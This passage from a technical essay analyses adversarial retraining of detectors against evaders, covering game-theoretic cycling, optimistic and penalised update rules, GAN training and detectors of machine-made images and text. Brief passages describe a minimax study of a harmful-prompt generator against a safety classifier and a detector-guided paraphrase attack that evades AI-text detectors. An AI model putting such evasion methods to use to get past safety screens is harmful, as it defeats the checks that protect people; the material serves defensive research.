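Li and colleagues tested RAD on emails from the Enron collection and on images of handwritten digits. They first compared it with an earlier algorithm that minimises adversarial risk directly but can handle only 10 to 30 features. On emails with 30 features, RAD performed nearly as well and ran much faster.

The larger tests used 2,000 word features for email and 784 pixels for digits, with three kinds of classifier: logistic regression, a support vector machine and a small neural network. The simulated evader tried to make items look benign but incurred a penalty for changing them. When the penalty was low, the ordinary classifiers did far worse, especially the two linear ones on email. The retrained versions kept high accuracy, precision and recall at almost any penalty. On unaltered items, they were never significantly worse than the ordinary classifiers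 and were sometimes better. In another test with more than two classes, images of 1 and 4 served as the malicious items, and the evader tried to get them classified as 2 or 7. The results were similar.

These results are encouraging about the algorithm but are weaker evidence about real contests, because the attacks in testing mostly came from the same kind of simulated evader as those in training. Li and colleagues did vary the evader's penalty for making changes, and RAD still performed well when the defender had assumed the wrong penalty, but that is a milder test than a new type of alteration.

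Li and colleagues also used data from an experiment in which people tried to get 10 spam and phishing emails past a filter. An earlier study had fitted a model to these people's behaviour, and RAD used the model as its simulated evader. The retrained filter caught more of the participants' emails than the ordinary filter did. People were also much less effective than the automated attacks, which suggested to the researchers that automated attacks overstate the danger in many settings. But the participants had written their emails against the earlier filter and had no chance to adapt to the retrained one.

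## Why gradual updates by both sides go in circles

In the idealised versions of latest-only and cumulative retraining, each side jumps to a best response. In practice, a defender may adjust the existing detector only a little on new data, and evaders may move only part of their traffic to a new disguise. In the two-trait game, these smaller steps make the swings smoother, but the swings don't die out.

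Let the detector check A with probability $\tfrac12 + x$, and let the evader disguise A with probability $\tfrac12 + y$. Multiplying out the four cases gives an evasion rate of $\tfrac12 + 2xy$. Apart from the constants, the two sides are playing

$$\min_x \max_y \; xy,$$

with the equilibrium at $x = y = 0$. Ignore for now that probabilities must stay between 0 and 1.

A gradient step moves a strategy in the direction that improves its own result fastest. The slope of $xy$ is $y$ in the detector's direction and $x$ in the evader's, so if both sides update at once with step size $\eta$,

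$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_t.$$

Each side's step depends only on where the other side is. Suppose the detector checks A too often while the evader disguises A and B equally often. The evader starts to disguise A more, and the detector responds by shifting towards B. When the detector reaches an even split, the evader's preference for disguising A is at its strongest, so the detector keeps shifting and checks B too often. The evader then shifts towards disguising B, which drives the detector back past the even split towards A.

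The distance from equilibrium grows with every step, because

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (x_t-\eta y_t)^2 + (y_t+\eta x_t)^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2).$$

Each round therefore multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the distance grows by about half a per cent per round, but after 1,000 rounds it is about 145 times its starting value. If the detector starts by checking A 60 per cent of the time and the evader starts evenly split, one of them reaches a probability of 0 or 1 after about 330 rounds.

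Smaller steps only slow the spiral down. With $\eta = 0.01$, each loop adds 3 per cent to the distance instead of 37, and takes about 628 rounds instead of 63. Even if the step size shrinks as $1/\sqrt t$, a common schedule, the distance still grows, reaching $\sqrt{T+1}$ times its starting value after $T$ rounds.

### The circle underneath

In the limit of infinitely small steps, the updates become the differential equations $dx/dt = -y$ and $dy/dt = x$. The squared distance from equilibrium, $x^2+y^2$, changes at the rate $-2xy + 2xy = 0$, so play follows an exact circle. Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System*, compare this to a mass on a spring. One player's strategy corresponds to the position, the other's to the momentum, and the distance from equilibrium to the energy.

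Learning rules other than gradient steps also circle. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, studied a family of rules called follow-the-regularised-leader. A player using such a rule adds up what each action would have earned so far and chooses the mixed strategy with the highest total minus a penalty. Fictitious play puts everything on the current leader, and the penalty (the regulariser) prevents this. An entropy-based penalty gives exponential weights, and a squared penalty gives a form of gradient learning.

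If both players use regularised learning rules in continuous time, and the zero-sum game has an interior equilibrium (one in which both sides use all their actions), play is provably recurrent, meaning that from almost every starting point it returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. This holds even if the two players use different regularisers.

The proof has two ingredients. One is a conserved quantity that generalises the squared distance. At an interior equilibrium, each side's strategy gives the same result against everything the opponent can do: a detector that checks A half the time misses half the items, whatever the disguise. So whatever one side gains relative to its equilibrium strategy, the other side loses, and the combined measure of distance from equilibrium stays constant. For exponential weights in the two-trait game, with $p$ and $q$ again the probabilities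 of checking and disguising A, the conserved quantity is

$$p(1-p)\,q(1-q).$$

If play starts at $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.5$, the product stays at 0.0225. The detector keeps swinging between checking A 90 per cent and 10 per cent of the time, and the evasion rate keeps swinging between 30 and 70 per cent.

The learning rules also preserve volume in the space of accumulated scores. Each player's scores change at a rate that depends only on the opponent's strategy, so a small cloud of starting points keeps the same volume as its points move, even though its shape changes. The cloud therefore can't shrink to a point, as it would if play from all those starts converged to one equilibrium.

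The conserved quantity confines the differences between scores to a bounded region, which constant volume alone would not do. A cloud of constant volume can't keep moving to new places inside a bounded region forever, so it eventually overlaps with where it has been. Henri Poincaré used this argument in 1890 for the motion of three bodies under gravity.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that when a game has no interior equilibrium, players gradually abandon the actions that no equilibrium uses and circle among the rest. If the detector could also run a check C that misses 90 per cent of items whatever the disguise, it would drop C and keep circling between A and B. Play converges to a single point only if the game has a unique equilibrium and neither side randomises in it. This would happen, for example, if one check beat all others against every disguise and one disguise worked best against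 that check.

### Rounds instead of continuous time

Real defenders deploy detectors in separate rounds, so each update is a discrete step along the tangent to the circle and lands slightly outside it. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that exponential weights also moves away from an interior equilibrium when both sides update simultaneously. The result covers other follow-the-regularised-leader rules and holds when the players use different step sizes or shrink them over time.

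*Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2019) shows that such play is also chaotic. The volume of a set of starting scores now grows exponentially, so small initial differences become large. With step size $\epsilon$, a small difference doubles in a time at most of order $1/\epsilon^2$. A defender who knows both sides' learning rules exactly may therefore still be unable to predict far ahead which detector the process will produce. Play moves toward the boundary, where some probabilities are close to zero, and *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) describes its behaviour there as potentially very hard to predict.

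How much this matters over a realistic period depends on the learning rate. The rate recommended earlier for exponential weights, $\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, is about 0.12 for two candidates and a year of daily rounds. Near the equilibrium of the two-trait game, each round multiplies the distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2/4}$, which doubles it over the year. Because the recommended rate falls as $T$ grows, the distance roughly doubles over a run of any length. If the detector starts by checking A 55 per cent of the time against an evenly split evader, play circles the equilibrium about three and a half times and ends about twice as far from it as it began.

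### What the averages are good for

Both sides in that example have low regret, so their average strategies must be close to equilibrium even though their current strategies are moving away from it. The regret bounds limit the duality gap of the averages to 0.062 after a year. The averages' actual gap is below 0.01, while the gap of the final strategies is about 0.13.

The gradient version shows why circling and good averages go together. Adding up the detector's steps gives

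$$x_0 - x_T = \eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} y_t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} y_t = \frac{x_0-x_T}{\eta T}.$$

If the detector's position stays bounded, the evader's average position goes to zero at rate $1/T$, and the same holds with the roles reversed. The evader spends as much time on one side of equilibrium as on the other. Bounded play is essential because in the unlimited game with simultaneous steps, $x_T$ grows exponentially and the averages diverge along with the strategies.

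Probabilities can't diverge in this way, but with a fixed step size $\eta$, the regret bound for exponential weights doesn't guarantee that the averages converge. Divided by $T$, the bound is $\ln N/(\eta T) + \eta/8$, and the second term doesn't shrink as $T$ grows. The bound is too pessimistic for two-by-two games. Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that gradient learning in these games has regret of order $\sqrt T$ with any fixed step size, so the averages do converge.

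As with fictitious play, the defender deploys the average by drawing one of the past detectors at random for each item. The guarantee doesn't cover averaging the old detectors' internal weights into a single new detector, which would be one more fixed target for evaders to study.

The mixture also has to go back far enough. On a circle, the average over half a loop is still 64 per cent as far from equilibrium as each individual point. With $\eta = 0.1$, a defender would need to keep the last 63 detectors to cover a full loop, and would get little benefit from mixing only the last 31.

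In general-sum games, low regret leads only to coarse correlated equilibria, which is a weaker guarantee about average play. These equilibria describe the joint record of both sides' moves, which pairs each detector with the attacks from the same round. A defender who draws old detectors independently of the attacks breaks this pairing, so the guarantee no longer applies to the mixture.

Cheung and Piliouras warn that averages can mislead anyone who cares about what happens along the way. In their example, two competing political parties might hold moderate positions on average while swinging between extremes. Similarly, a fraud detector's good average performance doesn't help customers who lost money to fraud in a bad month.

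### Taking turns

Detectors and evaders usually take turns instead of moving at the same moment. In the gradient model, this means that the evader responds to the detector's new position:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_{t+1}.$$

Only one subscript has changed, but play no longer spirals outwards. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, show that taking turns restores both ingredients of the continuous-time proof. The conserved quantity is now

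$$x_t^2 + y_t^2 - \eta\,x_t y_t.$$

Since $|xy|$ is at most half of $x^2+y^2$, this keeps play in a bounded orbit, a slightly squashed circle, for any step size below 2. With $\eta = 0.1$, the distance from equilibrium stays within about 5 per cent of its starting value, compared with the 145-fold growth under simultaneous steps. If play starts at a distance of 1, the averages are within about 0.02 of equilibrium after 1,000 rounds.

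When the two sides take turns, each move slides points parallel to one axis by an amount that depends only on the other coordinate. This changes a region's shape but preserves its volume (here, area). When both sides move at once, the area grows by a factor of $1+\eta^2$ per round.

The same paper proves that a player who takes turns and uses gradient steps has bounded regret against any opponent. In the two-trait version, each detector position faces the evader's position twice, once before the evader responds and once after. The detector's update rule implies $x_{t+1}^2 - x_t^2 = -\eta\,y_t(x_{t+1}+x_t)$, so the losses telescope. The detector's regret relative to any fixed position $x^*$ is

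$$\frac{(x_0-x^*)^2-(x_T-x^*)^2}{\eta} \;\le\; \frac{(x_0-x^*)^2}{\eta},$$

however long the contest lasts and whatever the evader does.

This proof requires unbounded positions. Cevher, Cutkosky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Alternation makes the adversary weaker in two-player games* that when positions are probabilities, gradient steps of a fixed size can have regret that grows in proportion to $T$. They therefore looked for other algorithms in a setting where each new detector first faces the attacks aimed at its predecessor and then the evaders' response to it.

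Ordinarily, no algorithm can guarantee regret below order $\sqrt T$. In the standard proof, the evader chooses a disguise by coin toss in each round. Every detector then misses half the items on average, but one of the two fixed checks does better by about $\sqrt T$ through luck. This proof fails when the two sides take turns, because the defender already knows half of what the next detector will face. A defender who answers the last attack catches everything in that half and beats both fixed checks by a wide margin. That strategy fails badly against other evaders, but Cevher and colleagues found algorithms with regret of order $T^{1/3}$ (up to logarithmic factors) against any evader, and of order $\log T$ with two actions. Hait, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Regret for Online Convex Optimization*, then showed that ordinary exponential weights also achieves $T^{1/3}$.

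In *Optimal Alternating Regret for Online Learning and Games*, Tao and Zheng (2026) removed the regret bound's dependence on $T$. Their variant of exponential weights gives extra weight to candidates that do well on the latest known attacks, and its regret never exceeds $8\ln N$ for losses between $-1$ and 1. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better than $2\ln N$. If both sides use the algorithm, the duality gap of their averages shrinks as $\ln N/T$.

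With ten candidates and a year of daily rounds, the bound limits the evasion rate to 1.3 percentage points above that of the best single candidate, compared with 5.6 points for exponential weights in the ordinary setting. With monthly rounds, the limit is about 40 points, which is too loose to be useful. The bound still concerns external regret, not policy regret. The defender also needs labels for the latest attacks before choosing the next detector, and labelling is often too slow for that.

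Low regret doesn't stop the circling. Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, followed alternating gradient steps in rock-paper-scissors, with the strategies confined to valid probabilities. At first, play repeatedly hit the boundary, and each time it lost some of its energy, a quantity closely related to the conserved one above. Eventually it settled into an orbit that no longer touched the boundary. Taking turns alone doesn't make the strategies themselves converge, but other changes to how the two sides update can.

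Nan and colleagues prove that the gap of the averages shrinks as $1/T$ in games with an interior equilibrium, provided the steps are small enough. In the two-trait game with $\eta = 0.5$, the largest step their theorem allows, the gap is at most $22/T$, or 0.06 after a year of daily rounds. For games without an interior equilibrium, they prove this rate only when play starts close enough to an equilibrium. They also simulated random games with up to 60 moves on one side and 120 on the other. Alternating steps showed the $1/T$ rate from random starting points, while simultaneous steps of the same fixed size failed to converge.

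## Update rules that settle, and detectors trained against generators

Plain gradient steps circle because each side reacts to where the other is and takes no account of where it is heading. Two older methods correct this by looking slightly ahead. The extragradient method takes a trial step, reads the slopes there, and then takes the real step from the original position using those slopes. In the game $\min_x \max_y xy$, with the detector at $x$ and the evader at $y$, this is

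$$x' = x_t - \eta y_t,\quad y' = y_t + \eta x_t,\qquad\text{then}\qquad x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y',\quad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x'.$$

Suppose the detector checks A 90 per cent of the time and the evader is evenly split, so that $x = 0.4$ and $y = 0$, and let $\eta = 0.5$. The trial step leads to $(0.4, 0.2)$. The real step, which uses the slopes there, leads to $(0.3, 0.2)$, which is closer to the equilibrium at zero than the starting point. The next trial step leads to $(0.2, 0.35)$ and the real one to $(0.125, 0.3)$, which is closer still.

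The optimistic method saves the trial step by assuming that the opponent's latest change will repeat itself:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta(2y_t - y_{t-1}),\qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta(2x_t - x_{t-1}).$$

The extrapolating method has nothing to extrapolate from at first, so it starts out like the plain method and begins moving toward the equilibrium a little later. The table gives the distance from equilibrium, ignoring the requirement that probabilities stay between 0 and 1.

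| Round | Plain steps | Extragradient | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.447 | 0.361 | 0.447 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.325 | 0.447 |
| 3 | 0.559 | 0.293 | 0.412 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.264 | 0.361 |
| 6 | 0.781 | 0.215 | 0.250 |

With $\eta = 0.1$, both methods shrink the distance by about half a per cent per round, the same rate at which plain simultaneous steps increase it. After 1,000 rounds, less than 1 per cent of the original distance remains.

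The optimistic method is more practical for a defender than extragradient. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) note in *The Harder Path* that extragradient needs two samples per iteration, whereas the optimistic method reuses the previous sample. A defender using extragradient would have to deploy a trial detector, watch evaders react and then withdraw it. A defender using the optimistic method only needs data from the last two rounds. If the share of attacks that disguise A has risen from 50 to 60 per cent, they train as if it were already 70.

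### Adding a penalty

Regularisation, the other standard cure, changes the game instead of the steps. Each side incurs a penalty for straying from the middle, so the game becomes

$$\min_x \max_y \; xy + \tfrac{\tau}{2}x^2 - \tfrac{\tau}{2}y^2,$$

and a plain gradient step becomes $x_{t+1} = (1-\eta\tau)x_t - \eta y_t$, with the matching change for the evader. The factor $1-\eta\tau$ pulls play inwards in every round. If $\tau = \eta$, the update is exactly the same as the extragradient update for this game, so the figures in the table apply to it as well.

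In the two-trait game the penalty doesn't move the resting point, because both sides already split evenly at equilibrium. In other games it does. If the equilibrium were for the detector to check A 70 per cent of the time against an evenly split evader, then with a penalty of $\tau = 0.2$ play would settle with the detector at 69 per cent and the evader at 46 per cent. To reach the true equilibrium, both sides have to reduce $\tau$ over time. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, report that a penalty tuned to a known number of rounds $T$ gives a duality gap of order $\log T/T$, but only in the final round. A shrinking penalty gives a guarantee for every round, at a slower rate of about $t^{-1/4}$.

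They also summarise what theorists have proved about looking ahead. If both players of a zero-sum game with finitely many moves use the extragradient or optimistic gradient method, the gap of the strategies they actually play shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$. In any particular game the gap eventually shrinks exponentially, as in the two-trait game, but how soon this begins depends on the payoffs. Anchored versions, which also pull each step slightly back towards the starting point, shrink the gap as $1/T$, the best rate possible for a method that uses only slopes.

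Cai, Luo and colleagues also reach $1/T$, with a different method. Each player privately runs a no-regret algorithm and deploys the average of all the strategies it has recommended so far, so the last iterate is an average and has the average's guarantee. Because expected losses are linear in the probabilities, each player can work out the opponent's newest private strategy from the change in the deployed average and pass the result to its algorithm. A defender would have to draw one of its past private detectors at random for each item, and the evader would have to do the equivalent.

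### Why fast convergence requires forgetting

Exponential weights also has an optimistic version, which counts the latest round's losses twice. Its averages do very well, and many researchers expected its last iterate to match that of the optimistic gradient method. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, prove that it doesn't. For any small $\delta$ there is a two-by-two game in which the gap is still large after $1/\delta$ rounds. In detection terms, the evasion rates are:

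| | Disguise 1 | Disguise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | $\tfrac12+\delta$ | $\tfrac12$ |
| Detector 2 | 0 | 1 |

At first the evader favours disguise 2, which always beats detector 2, and the defender moves almost entirely to detector 1. Disguise 1 is now better for the evader, but only by $\delta$, so the evader drifts towards it very slowly. Once more than about half the items carry disguise 1, the defender ought to bring back detector 2. But during the drift detector 1 has built up a much lower total loss than detector 2, and exponential weights keep favouring it until that gap closes. Meanwhile the evader keeps moving towards disguise 1, and play leaves the equilibrium again.

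The optimistic gradient method doesn't store such a lead. Once detector 1 has a probability of 1, further evidence in its favour has no effect, so the first evidence against it starts to lower its probability. The paper calls this forgetting. It concerns how the rule accumulates evidence, and it doesn't contradict the earlier finding that defenders should keep old evasions in the training set, because a defender can store every sample and still cap the lead that one detector can build over another.

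Optimistic exponential weights does come close to equilibrium in some rounds. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games* proves that, in two-by-two games whose equilibrium uses every move, the smallest gap in the first $T$ rounds is at most of order $T^{-1/6}$. The average gap over those rounds can fall as slowly as $1/\log T$. To benefit from the rounds with a small gap, a defender would have to recognise them, which requires knowing how well the evader's best response would do.

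Optimism also speeds up convergence under cumulative retraining, but only for the averages. In *Optimism Without Regularization*, Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025) add optimism to fictitious play by counting the latest round twice. They prove that the two sides' total regret then stays bounded in two-by-two games with a single equilibrium that uses every move. In the two-trait game, with both sides starting at A and choosing A in a tie, the gap of the averages falls to at most $1/t$, but the detector in use repeats the same four-round cycle as under latest-only retraining.

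### What each side gets to see

These rates assume that each player learns how each of its options would have done against the opponent's current odds. The guarantees are weaker with bandit feedback, where each player sees only the result of its own move. Averages still converge at $t^{-1/2}$, but the last iterate can't match that rate. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues proved in 2025 that its gap can't shrink faster than $t^{-1/3}$ in expectation, or $t^{-1/4}$ by a stricter measure that penalises occasional bad rounds more heavily.

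The reason is that an opponent close to equilibrium is hard to learn from. In their example, the evader's equilibrium is an even split between two disguises, and against an even split both detectors miss half the items. The defender's best mix of detectors depends on an unknown number $\varepsilon$, which affects the miss rates only when the evader departs from the even split. If the evader departs from it by $\delta$, the effect on the miss rates is of order $\delta\varepsilon$, which takes about $1/(\delta\varepsilon)^2$ rounds to detect. Suppose both errors have to shrink as $T^{-a}$. The defender then needs about $T^{4a}$ rounds and has only $T$, so $a$ can be at most $1/4$.

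The rate in expectation is better because the evader may stray far from equilibrium in a few rounds, as long as those rounds are rare enough to have little effect on the average. If they make up a share $T^{-a}$ of all rounds, the defender gets $T^{1-a}$ informative rounds and needs $T^{2a}$, which allows $a = 1/3$. An algorithm in the same paper achieves this by using a shared random number to make both players explore in the same rounds, but a defender and an evader won't share one.

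Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, removed the need for coordination. Their algorithm adds a penalty that grows without limit as any move's probability approaches zero, so both sides keep trying every move. The penalty's weight shrinks over time. With high probability, the algorithm's gap stays below order $t^{-1/4}$, up to a logarithmic factor, in every round. They did not compute the constants, which they expect to be large in theory and reasonable in practice. Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, obtained the same rate for games in which the situation changes from move to move, as long as play reaches every situation reasonably often.

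Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* that letting each player see the opponent's action as well as the result restores the faster last-iterate rate of $t^{-1/2}$. Their algorithm estimates the payoff table, solves the estimated game with a penalty added, and plays the solution for a period twice as long as the last one, so it updates only about ten times in the first 1,000 rounds.

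| What each side learns per round | Best last-iterate rate | Rounds to a gap of 0.1 if the constant is 1 | What this means for a defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| How every option would have done | $t^{-1}$ | 10 | Stores and labels all attacks, and runs them through every candidate |
| Its own result and the opponent's move | $t^{-1/2}$ | 100 | Learns whether each item got through and which disguise it used |
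| Its own result only | $t^{-1/3}$ in expectation, $t^{-1/4}$ with high probability | 1,000 or 10,000 | Learns the total fraud loss but never sees the items |

A defender with good analysts may be in the first or second row, but the theorems assume both players have the same information. An evader who sends test items learns whether they pass, which puts the evader in the third row. To be in the second row, the evader would have to know which check the defender ran on each item, which a sensible defender hides.

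### When the evader follows another rule

In all of these results, both players run the prescribed algorithm. In the simplest case, it may be enough for one of them to do so. Suppose the detector takes optimistic steps with $\eta = 0.1$ and the evader takes plain ones. If they take turns, play still spirals inwards, and the distance from equilibrium shrinks by half a per cent per round. If they move simultaneously, the inward and outward effects almost cancel, and the distance grows by about 5 per cent over 1,000 rounds.

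The optimistic detector settles only if the evader takes small steps in whatever direction currently most increases its evasion rate. If the evader instead alternates, disguising A for 20 rounds and then B for 20 rounds, the detector swings between always checking A and always checking B for as long as the alternation continues. The evasion rate averages about one half, so the evader gains little overall.

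No update rule for the detector can fix this in general because, as the earlier coin-toss example showed, no algorithm can keep up with the best choice for each separate round against an arbitrary opponent. The shortfall, called dynamic regret, stays small in the dynamics of Cai, Luo and colleagues only because both players follow the method. For opponents who don't follow it, Zhang proves that the learner approaches a best response to their strategy if that strategy settles down anyway. An evader could exploit this by behaving predictably for a long time and then changing.

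### Neural detectors and generators

Machine-learning researchers have run a version of this contest since 2014 in generative adversarial networks (GANs). A generator network produces fake items, such as images, and a discriminator network is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The discriminator is a detector, although most researchers who train GANs want the generator and discard the discriminator. In the ideal equilibrium, the fakes match the real data perfectly and the discriminator gives every item a probability of one half of being real. A detector that converged to this point would be useless to a defender. Malicious items usually can't match benign ones perfectly because they still have to do harm, but generated images have no such constraint.

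Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced the problem to one parameter per side. In their Dirac-GAN, all real items sit at 0, all fakes sit at $\theta$, and the detector gives an item at $x$ the score $\psi x$, where a high score means fake. With the usual GAN loss and very small steps, play near the equilibrium $\theta = \psi = 0$ follows

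$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\tfrac12\psi,\qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt} = \tfrac12\theta,$$

which is the circle of the two-trait game again. If the fakes lie to the right of the real items, the detector learns a positive slope and the generator moves left. The slope is steepest just as the fakes reach the real items, so the generator overshoots, and the same thing happens on the other side.

A gradient penalty damps the circle. It adds $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$ to the detector's loss, which discourages scores that change steeply near the data. Whether play settles depends on the eigenvalues of the system, whose real part gives the rate of growth or decay and whose imaginary part gives the speed of rotation:

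$$\lambda = -\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - \frac14}.$$

Without a penalty, the detector and generator circle the equilibrium without getting closer to it. At a penalty strength of $\gamma = 0.2$, each loop shrinks their distance from equilibrium by about 70 per cent, and at $\gamma = 1$ the rotation stops. A much stronger penalty slows convergence because the detector reacts too weakly to guide the generator. Adding random noise to the items damps the rotation in a similar way.

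For full-sized networks, Mescheder and colleagues prove only local convergence. Their proof assumes that training starts close enough to an equilibrium and that the generator can reproduce the real data exactly. In practice, the penalty kept training stable on a dataset of images in 1,000 categories, where unpenalised training quickly collapsed to a few kinds of output. They add that even measuring convergence is hard for data of this kind.

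The theorems for zero-sum games don't carry over to networks because they require a loss that is convex in one side's choice and concave in the other's. Mixed strategies guarantee such a loss, but *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that network weights don't, and so classes the GAN stabilisers as practical methods rather than exact solvers. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) proves fast convergence for a generator of harmful prompts and a classifier that screens them, but it treats each side as choosing a probability distribution directly. Real networks can only approximate the updates used in that proof.

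### Different speeds and mixtures of networks

Another popular stabiliser, two-timescale updating, lets one side learn much faster than the other. The fast side stays close to its best response, so the slow side faces an almost predictable opponent. Mescheder and colleagues found that this doesn't help in the Dirac-GAN. Different speeds only stretch the circle into an ellipse, because the detector has no best response to stay close to. Whenever the fakes are away from zero, a steeper slope is always better. With the penalty, the detector does have a best response, which near equilibrium is $\psi = \theta/(2\gamma)$. A fast detector then stays near that value, and the generator moves straight towards zero.

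Even successful training may end at what game theorists call a local Nash equilibrium, from which neither side can gain by a small change of its weights. Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks*, warn that such a point can be arbitrarily far from a real equilibrium. A classifier may also learn to flag one kind of fake and forget it once the generator stops producing it. Their remedy is to keep a collection of networks on each side:

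1. Compute the equilibrium odds for the game between the stored classifiers and the stored generators.
2. Train a new classifier against the generator mixture, and a new generator against the classifier mixture.
3. If the newcomers do better than the mixtures, add them and repeat. Otherwise stop.

In the two-trait game, this procedure stores both checks and both disguises, finds the even split and stops there, whereas the RAD loop stopped with every attack getting through. Using mixtures also removes the local traps, because moving a little probability to a very different network changes the mixture only slightly. But the result depends on the search in the second step. A stronger search might still find a network that beats the mixture, so Oliehoek and colleagues call the end point a resource-bounded equilibrium. Tian and Rizoiu use simpler, even mixtures, and each of their updates is only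 a partial best response.

### Recent detectors of machine-made images and text

In *SPARED*, Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter language model that can read images to detect fakes made by an image editor. After initial training on labelled examples, the detector learned from photographs altered by the unmodified editor. The researchers then froze the detector, trained the editor to fool it, and retrained the detector on the improved editor's fakes. They repeated this cycle once. On an outside benchmark of generated and edited images, the detector's accuracy rose from 69.6 per cent to 72.1, 76.0 and then 79.5, with gains on both real and fake images.

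The controls make this more convincing than the trend alone. The detector that started at 72.1 per cent reached only 74.3 after further training on the same fakes, and 73.7 after training on new photographs altered by the untrained editor. Adapting the editor to the detector therefore seems to produce gains beyond those from more data and more training. The results on the second benchmark are less clear, since further training on the old fakes scored 88.0 per cent, slightly more than one adversarial round (87.6). Adversarial training did better only after the second round, at 92.2.

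The editor's reward counted a success only if a separate model confirmed that the editor had made the requested change. Without this rule, the editor learned to change less, and the retrained detector's accuracy fell to 66.7 per cent because it labelled most real photographs as fake. Even with the rule, accuracy on images from one family of generators fell from 86.5 to 73.1 per cent between the last two versions, while the average over ten families rose from 90.2 to 92.8 per cent.

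These results provide little evidence about convergence. The editor went through only two rounds of training, and the detector's gains (2.5, 3.9 and 3.5 points) show no sign of levelling off. The benchmarks also contain fixed images, so they don't measure how often a newly trained editor would fool the final detector. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) says that earlier studies had not explicitly analysed how the contest between generators and detectors develops over time.

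Bao and colleagues also tested *UniGenDet* (2026), a rival method that couples the generator and detector more tightly by training the generator to match the features its detector associates with real images. The detector was 99.2 per cent accurate on one set of generated images, but it classified practically every image as fake on the benchmark where SPARED reached 79.5 per cent. Training against its own generator had made it very good at a task that didn't resemble this benchmark.

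For machine-written text, *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) introduced GREATER, which updates an attacker and then a detector within each training step, so that the detector trains on easy attacks before hard ones. *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026) presents REACT, another detector trained in alternation with an attacker, and compares it with GREATER on the DetectRL benchmark. With 32 training examples, REACT reached 99.5 per cent accuracy, GREATER 90.2 and an ordinary detector 86.1. With 64 examples, all three exceeded 99 per cent, so this kind of training may help mainly when data is scarce.

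Several rounds seem to matter because a detector soon stops learning from a fixed attacker. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) trains a detector of false statements in generated text and finds that a generator updated only once quickly stops providing useful examples. The same effect can make a single retraining look more successful than it would be against an attacker that adapts. *MASH* (2026) presents a program that rewrites machine text in a human style. Fine-tuning a detector on 1,000 human texts and 1,000 rewritten ones cut the program's success rate to nearly zero in most subject areas, but somewhat reduced the detector's accuracy on ordinary text. The test did not include adapting the program to the new detector.

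An attacker from outside the training loop is a harder test for a detector than the one it trained against. RADAR, an earlier text detector, was trained against a program that paraphrases machine text to hide its origin. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025) attacked it with a paraphraser guided by a detector's scores, and RADAR's detection rate fell significantly. The attack didn't need access to the target detector, because paraphrases chosen to evade one detector also evaded the others in the study.

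## Retraining when the data depend on the deployed detector

The last few sections treated the evader as a second player with a known learning rule. Real defenders rarely know that rule, and see only that the incoming data change when they deploy a new detector. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) built a theory of retraining on this fact alone in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if making it changes what it predicts. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as a promise, performs an act instead of describing one (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*). Perdomo and colleagues give fraud detection as an example, because fraudsters adapt to the system in use.

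Let $\theta$ be the detector's parameters and $D(\theta)$ the distribution of labelled items that arrive while that detector is deployed. The map $D$ contains everything the theory assumes about evaders. It doesn't change over time, so the same detector always produces the same distribution. Evaders in this model therefore respond only to the current detector and have no memory of earlier ones.

Repeated risk minimisation fits each new detector to the data that the last one produced:

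$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta),$$

where $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the loss on item $z$. This is latest-only retraining, except that the defender uses everything from the last round, including benign items and caught attacks.

A detector is performatively stable if this step leaves it unchanged. Its performative risk, $\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$, is its expected loss on the data that result from deploying it. A detector is performatively optimal if no other detector has a lower performative risk. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, match stable detectors with Nash equilibria and optimal ones with Stackelberg equilibria.

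### When retraining converges

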